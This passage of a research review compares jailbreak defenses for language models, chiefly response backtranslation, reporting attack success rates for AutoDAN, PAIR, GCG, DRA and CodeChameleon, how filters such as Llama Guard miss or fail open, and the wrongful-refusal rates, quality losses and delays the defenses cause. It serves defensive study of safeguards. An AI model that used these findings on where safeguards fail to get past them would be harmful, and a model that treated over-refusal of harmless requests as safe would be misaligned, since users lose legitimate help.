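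Both of these later papers were promoting rival methods. Zhao and colleagues' defense, SafeProbing, interrupts an answer at random points, adds the words "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". It averaged 95.1% on Qwen and 98.2% on Mistral. The full version uses a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model for this check, but a version without fine-tuning also beat backtranslation. Averaged over AutoDAN-Turbo, DRA and ReNeLLM on the AdvBench requests, that version scored 90.3% on Qwen and 87.4% on Mistral, compared with 77.1% and 68.1% for backtranslation.

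Researchers usually tune their own method more than the baselines, so SafeProbing's lead may be somewhat inflated. This matters less for the comparison between backtranslation and self-evaluation, since both were baselines. A second judge, GPT-4.1, gave similar results on Qwen. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most harmful, answers to DRA attacks scored 2.47 with backtranslation, 3.42 with self-evaluation and 1.26 with SafeProbing.

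### Trained filters

An operator could instead check both the prompt and the answer with a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters on 417 harmful requests. They did not test backtranslation, but they used several of the same attacks and target models as Zhao and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison.

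On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard failed to flag 13% of AutoDAN attacks and 9% of PAIR attacks at either stage. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that Xin and colleagues used as a filter without special training, missed 5% of the AutoDAN attacks and none of the PAIR attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' test on the same model, backtranslation let through 22% of AutoDAN attacks and 16% of PAIR attacks. Xin and colleagues' attacks were more effective against undefended Mistral, and their miss rates include attempts that produced nothing harmful. Both differences should have made the filters look worse, but the two studies also used different requests and judges.

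The filters also miss some attacks. CodeChameleon, an attack that hides an encrypted request in a coding task, got past Llama Guard 45% of the time on Vicuna-7B, though only 12% of those attacks produced an answer that the judge counted as harmful. Prompt Guard, another Meta classifier, missed almost no attacks in most of the tests, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its low miss rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

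Zhao and colleagues' results don't show how backtranslation compares with Llama Guard, because they used Llama Guard 3 to judge which answers were harmful. An output filter that used the same classifier in the same way would block every answer the test counts as harmful and automatically score 100%. *Prefix Probing* avoids this problem by using labelled datasets. On these, the best trained classifiers reached an average F1 of 85.6. Llama Guard 3 reached 78.9, which is about level with backtranslation's best result and well above its scores on most models.

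## What it costs: wrongful refusals, answer quality and time

The defense checks every request, so people with harmless requests also face wrongful refusals and longer waits. The user gets either the initial response O, unedited, or the fixed refusal text, so only refusals can lower answer quality.

Wrongful refusals often happen because the backtranslation model B infers the wrong prompt. Suppose someone asks about the history of door locks, and the answer mentions burglars in passing. If B infers the prompt "Explain how to break into a house", the target model M will probably refuse it, and the defense will then refuse the original question.

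### The likelihood filter

Wang and colleagues found that B occasionally inferred a request that did not match the answer, and they added the likelihood filter to catch these cases. The filter measures how probable the first N tokens of O would be if the inferred prompt S' had been the real one:

ℓ = (1/N) Σ log P_M(Oᵢ | S', O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to N.

At this step, M only scores the tokens already in O. The UCLA team set N to 150 and discarded S' when the average ℓ fell below −2.0. With natural logarithms, this threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% per token.

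For example, if an answer has four tokens and M gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 after reading S', the average of their logarithms is −1.38. That is above the threshold, so the system keeps S' and sends it to M. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, the average is −2.30, which is below the threshold, so the system drops S' and returns O.

Averaging over many tokens keeps one improbable token from dominating the score, a benefit that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. When S' is plainly harmful, M is likely to refuse it, so M gives a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is a plan" a very low probability. A single token with a probability of one in a million has a logarithm of −13.8, which would lower a four-token average by about 3.5 but a 150-token average by only 0.09. The long window probably also makes the filter lenient, because M can predict much of a long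 answer from its earlier part, regardless of S'.

The filter also fails open: when it drops a guess, the system releases O without asking M about any other request. This is the right result for a harmless prompt, but it lets a jailbreak through. Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on Vicuna, using PAIR attacks and MT-Bench, a set of 80 harmless prompts on which GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10:

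| Setting | PAIR attacks stopped | Answer quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 8% | 6.80 |
| Defense without the filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| Threshold of −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Threshold of −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

At a threshold of −2.0, the filter recovered a third of the lost quality without letting more attacks through. The stricter threshold of −1.0 recovered only 0.06 points more and let through two more of the 50 attacks. Wang and colleagues chose −2.0 based on this test and used it in their main experiments. Those experiments included the same attack and quality benchmark, so their main results for Vicuna may be slightly too favorable.

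They believe a threshold of −2.0 already removes most of the unreasonable guesses. If so, most of the remaining loss of 0.46 points has another cause. B may have inferred prompts that fit the answer but sounded harmful, or the search for refusal phrases may have matched harmless text.

The UCLA team did not use the filter on GPT-3.5-turbo because the filter needs token probabilities. A company that runs its own closed model has access to those probabilities, so it could use the filter.

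### Quality on ordinary requests

The loss was much smaller on the other two models. GPT-3.5's average score fell from 8.71 to 8.60 and Llama-2's from 7.36 to 7.26. If GPT-4 gave each wrongful refusal a 1 and nothing else changed, each drop would equal about one wrongful refusal in 80 prompts, compared with about six on Vicuna. Drops this small could also be due to chance.

Paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's quality score less than backtranslation did, to 6.69, but it lowered GPT-3.5's score more, to 8.43. SmoothLLM lowered scores the most on all three models, with GPT-3.5 falling to 7.35, because the model answers a garbled prompt. Response check, the self-rating method, left Vicuna at 6.74 but stopped far fewer attacks on that model.

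The choice of backtranslation model modestly affected answer quality. With Vicuna as the target, the quality score was 6.42 when GPT-3.5 inferred the prompts, 6.34 with Vicuna and 6.16 with Llama-2.

Zhao and colleagues measured answer quality on newer models with JustEval, a set of 800 varied instructions, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 5. Backtranslation lowered the average score by 3% on Qwen2.5-7B (from 4.64 to 4.48) and by 8% on Mistral-7B (from 4.38 to 4.02). Self-evaluation scored slightly higher than backtranslation on both models, at 4.51 and 4.12.

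They also tested the models on GSM, a collection of school mathematics problems. Qwen solved 81% with or without the defense, but Mistral solved 49% without it and 44% with it. Since the defense doesn't change the models' solutions, it probably refused about a tenth of the problems that Mistral would have solved. The drop in Mistral's JustEval score suggests a similar rate, about 11% of the instructions, if refusals scored 1. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the defense refused mathematics problems. Mistral was guessing the prompts itself in this test, and the instruction to "give the most harmful one" may have led it to invent harmful requests.

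### Harmless requests that sound harmful

General benchmarks are a poor test of how the defense handles sensitive subjects, where it is most likely to make mistakes. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, and if none of them is about drug doses or self-defense, a defense could refuse every question on those subjects without losing a point.

XSTest is a benchmark for finding such failures. Its safe prompts contain alarming words, such as a request for a murder plot for a novel. If M writes the plot, B may well infer "Plan a murder", because it is instructed to look for the most harmful reading. The filter offers little protection, because the plot is also a fairly plausible answer to that request. M then refuses S', so the novelist doesn't get the plot.

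Zhao and colleagues counted refusals of XSTest's safe prompts on five models. The table also includes their own defense, SafeProbing, in the version without fine-tuning, and RobustAligned, which deletes random parts of the prompt and checks the resulting answers:

| Target | Backtranslation | Share of 250 prompts | SafeProbing | RobustAligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 14.8% | 23 | 165 |
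| Mistral-7B | 57 | 22.8% | 17 | 195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 6.0% | 5 | 167 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 16.0% | 28 | 153 |
| GLM-4-9B | 45 | 18.0% | 27 | 141 |

The paper gives only the counts. The percentages assume that Zhao and colleagues used all 250 safe prompts. That total comes from a survey of jailbreak defenses by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested 16 defenses but not backtranslation. Zhao and colleagues give no count for the undefended models, so it is unclear whether the figures include prompts that a model would have refused anyway.

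*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the side effects of 11 defenses, again not including backtranslation, and also tested models with no defense. Undefended, Mistral fully refused 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, or one of 250. The defense therefore seems to have caused nearly all of the 57 refusals on Mistral. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B fully refused 4.8%, or 12 prompts, so the defense may have added very few to its total of 15.

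Llama may have a low count of wrongful refusals because the phrase list misses its refusals, in which case the system would release harmful answers as well as harmless ones. That could also explain why backtranslation stopped few additional attacks on that model. GLM-4 fits this pattern less well, since the defense refused 45 safe prompts there but still added little protection against two of the four attacks.

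With backtranslation, Mistral fully refused 22.8% of safe prompts, more than with most of the other defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested on it. The rate was 0.8% with Llama Guard, 2.4% with SmoothLLM, 4.8% with self-evaluation and 11.6% with a perplexity filter. It was much higher, at 80.8%, with Self-Defend, which has a model screen the prompt for harm.

However, comparisons across studies are rough. For self-evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues report a full refusal rate of 19.2%. Mia and colleagues report 5.2% even with partial refusals included, which is lower than the 8.0% they measured on the same model with no defense.

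When attacks are rare, even a defense with a low rate of wrongful refusals can refuse more harmless requests than jailbreaks. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the defense wrongly refused 1% of the rest, it would refuse about ten harmless requests for every jailbreak it received.

Models that already refuse most harmful requests also have less to gain from the defense. Mia and colleagues ranked their set-ups by safety, usefulness and efficiency, weighted equally, and using no defense ranked in the top three for both of their models. That ranking used plain harmful requests, which the undefended models almost always handled safely. Nine jailbreak attacks, by contrast, succeeded against undefended Llama-3.1-8B 34% of the time on average.

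### Running time

The defense adds a guess, a scoring step and a second answer from M. Wang and colleagues timed it on Vicuna-13B with a single graphics card and a limit of 300 output tokens. The times are averages per prompt:

| Defense | Harmless prompts (MT-Bench) | GCG attack prompts | GCG attacks stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.56 s | 53.84 s | 8% |
| Paraphrasing | 45.42 s | 31.69 s | 84% |
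| Backtranslation with early stopping | 49.86 s | 61.70 s | 96% |
| Response check | 65.84 s | 82.37 s | 30% |
| Backtranslation | 86.91 s | 78.22 s | 98% |
| SmoothLLM | 128.12 s | 88.17 s | 92% |

The basic version roughly doubled the time for a harmless prompt. Most of the extra time was spent generating M's answer to the inferred prompt. The user never sees this answer, and the defense only checks whether it is a refusal, so M can be stopped early. Stopping after 20 tokens reduced the added time from about 45 seconds to 8 and lowered defense success from 98% to 96%, a difference of one request out of 50.

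Early stopping works only if M refuses at the start of its answer. Some models write out their reasoning first, so the system would have to wait for that to finish or risk missing the refusal. Wang and colleagues don't report answer quality with early stopping. Quality might improve, because the phrase search is less likely to match a word such as "illegal" by accident in a shorter text.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar slowdown on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Backtranslation added 6.34 seconds per JustEval prompt, so the system took 2.19 times as long as the undefended model. With self-evaluation, it took 1.30 times as long, since the model writes only one extra response. The larger slowdown suggests that they let backtranslation's second answer run to its full length. With early stopping, the UCLA figures imply that backtranslation would take only 1.20 times as long as no defense, which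 is close to self-evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues found that the time other defenses add varies widely. SmoothLLM took about six times as long as no defense on all six of their models, while self-evaluation added between 3% and 12%. In the UCLA test, SmoothLLM took about three times as long as no defense, but it used only three altered copies of each prompt.

### Why the answer appears late

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. With the backtranslation defense, the system has to hold back the whole answer until the last check ends. M's refusal of the inferred prompt may come only after O is complete, and by then the user would have read the harmful text.

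The slowdown figures understate the wait a user would notice. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the undefended model took about 5.3 seconds per answer, but a user could have started reading almost at once. With the defense, the user would see nothing for nearly 12 seconds. Early stopping would shorten this, but the user would still have to wait for the model to finish its original response and for the backtranslation model to guess the prompt. *Prefix Probing* describes methods that need several model passes, including backtranslation, as unsuitable for real-time use.

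A defense that checks the prompt can start before the target model has answered. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks the prompt into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from it and looks for missing information, while another check looks for harmful intent. These checks run while the target model writes its answer. The system holds the answer back until they finish, but the total wait depends mainly on whichever takes longer, the checks or the answer. Backtranslation can't run in parallel like this, because B needs the answer to infer the prompt.

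*Prefix Probing*'s own method is faster still. It compares how likely the model is to open with a refusal versus agreement, reusing computation the model has already done on the prompt. This added 3 to 15 milliseconds on the eight models tested, so the model could begin displaying its answer almost immediately. But both faster methods judge the prompt, so they give up the main advantage that Wang and colleagues claim for working from the response.
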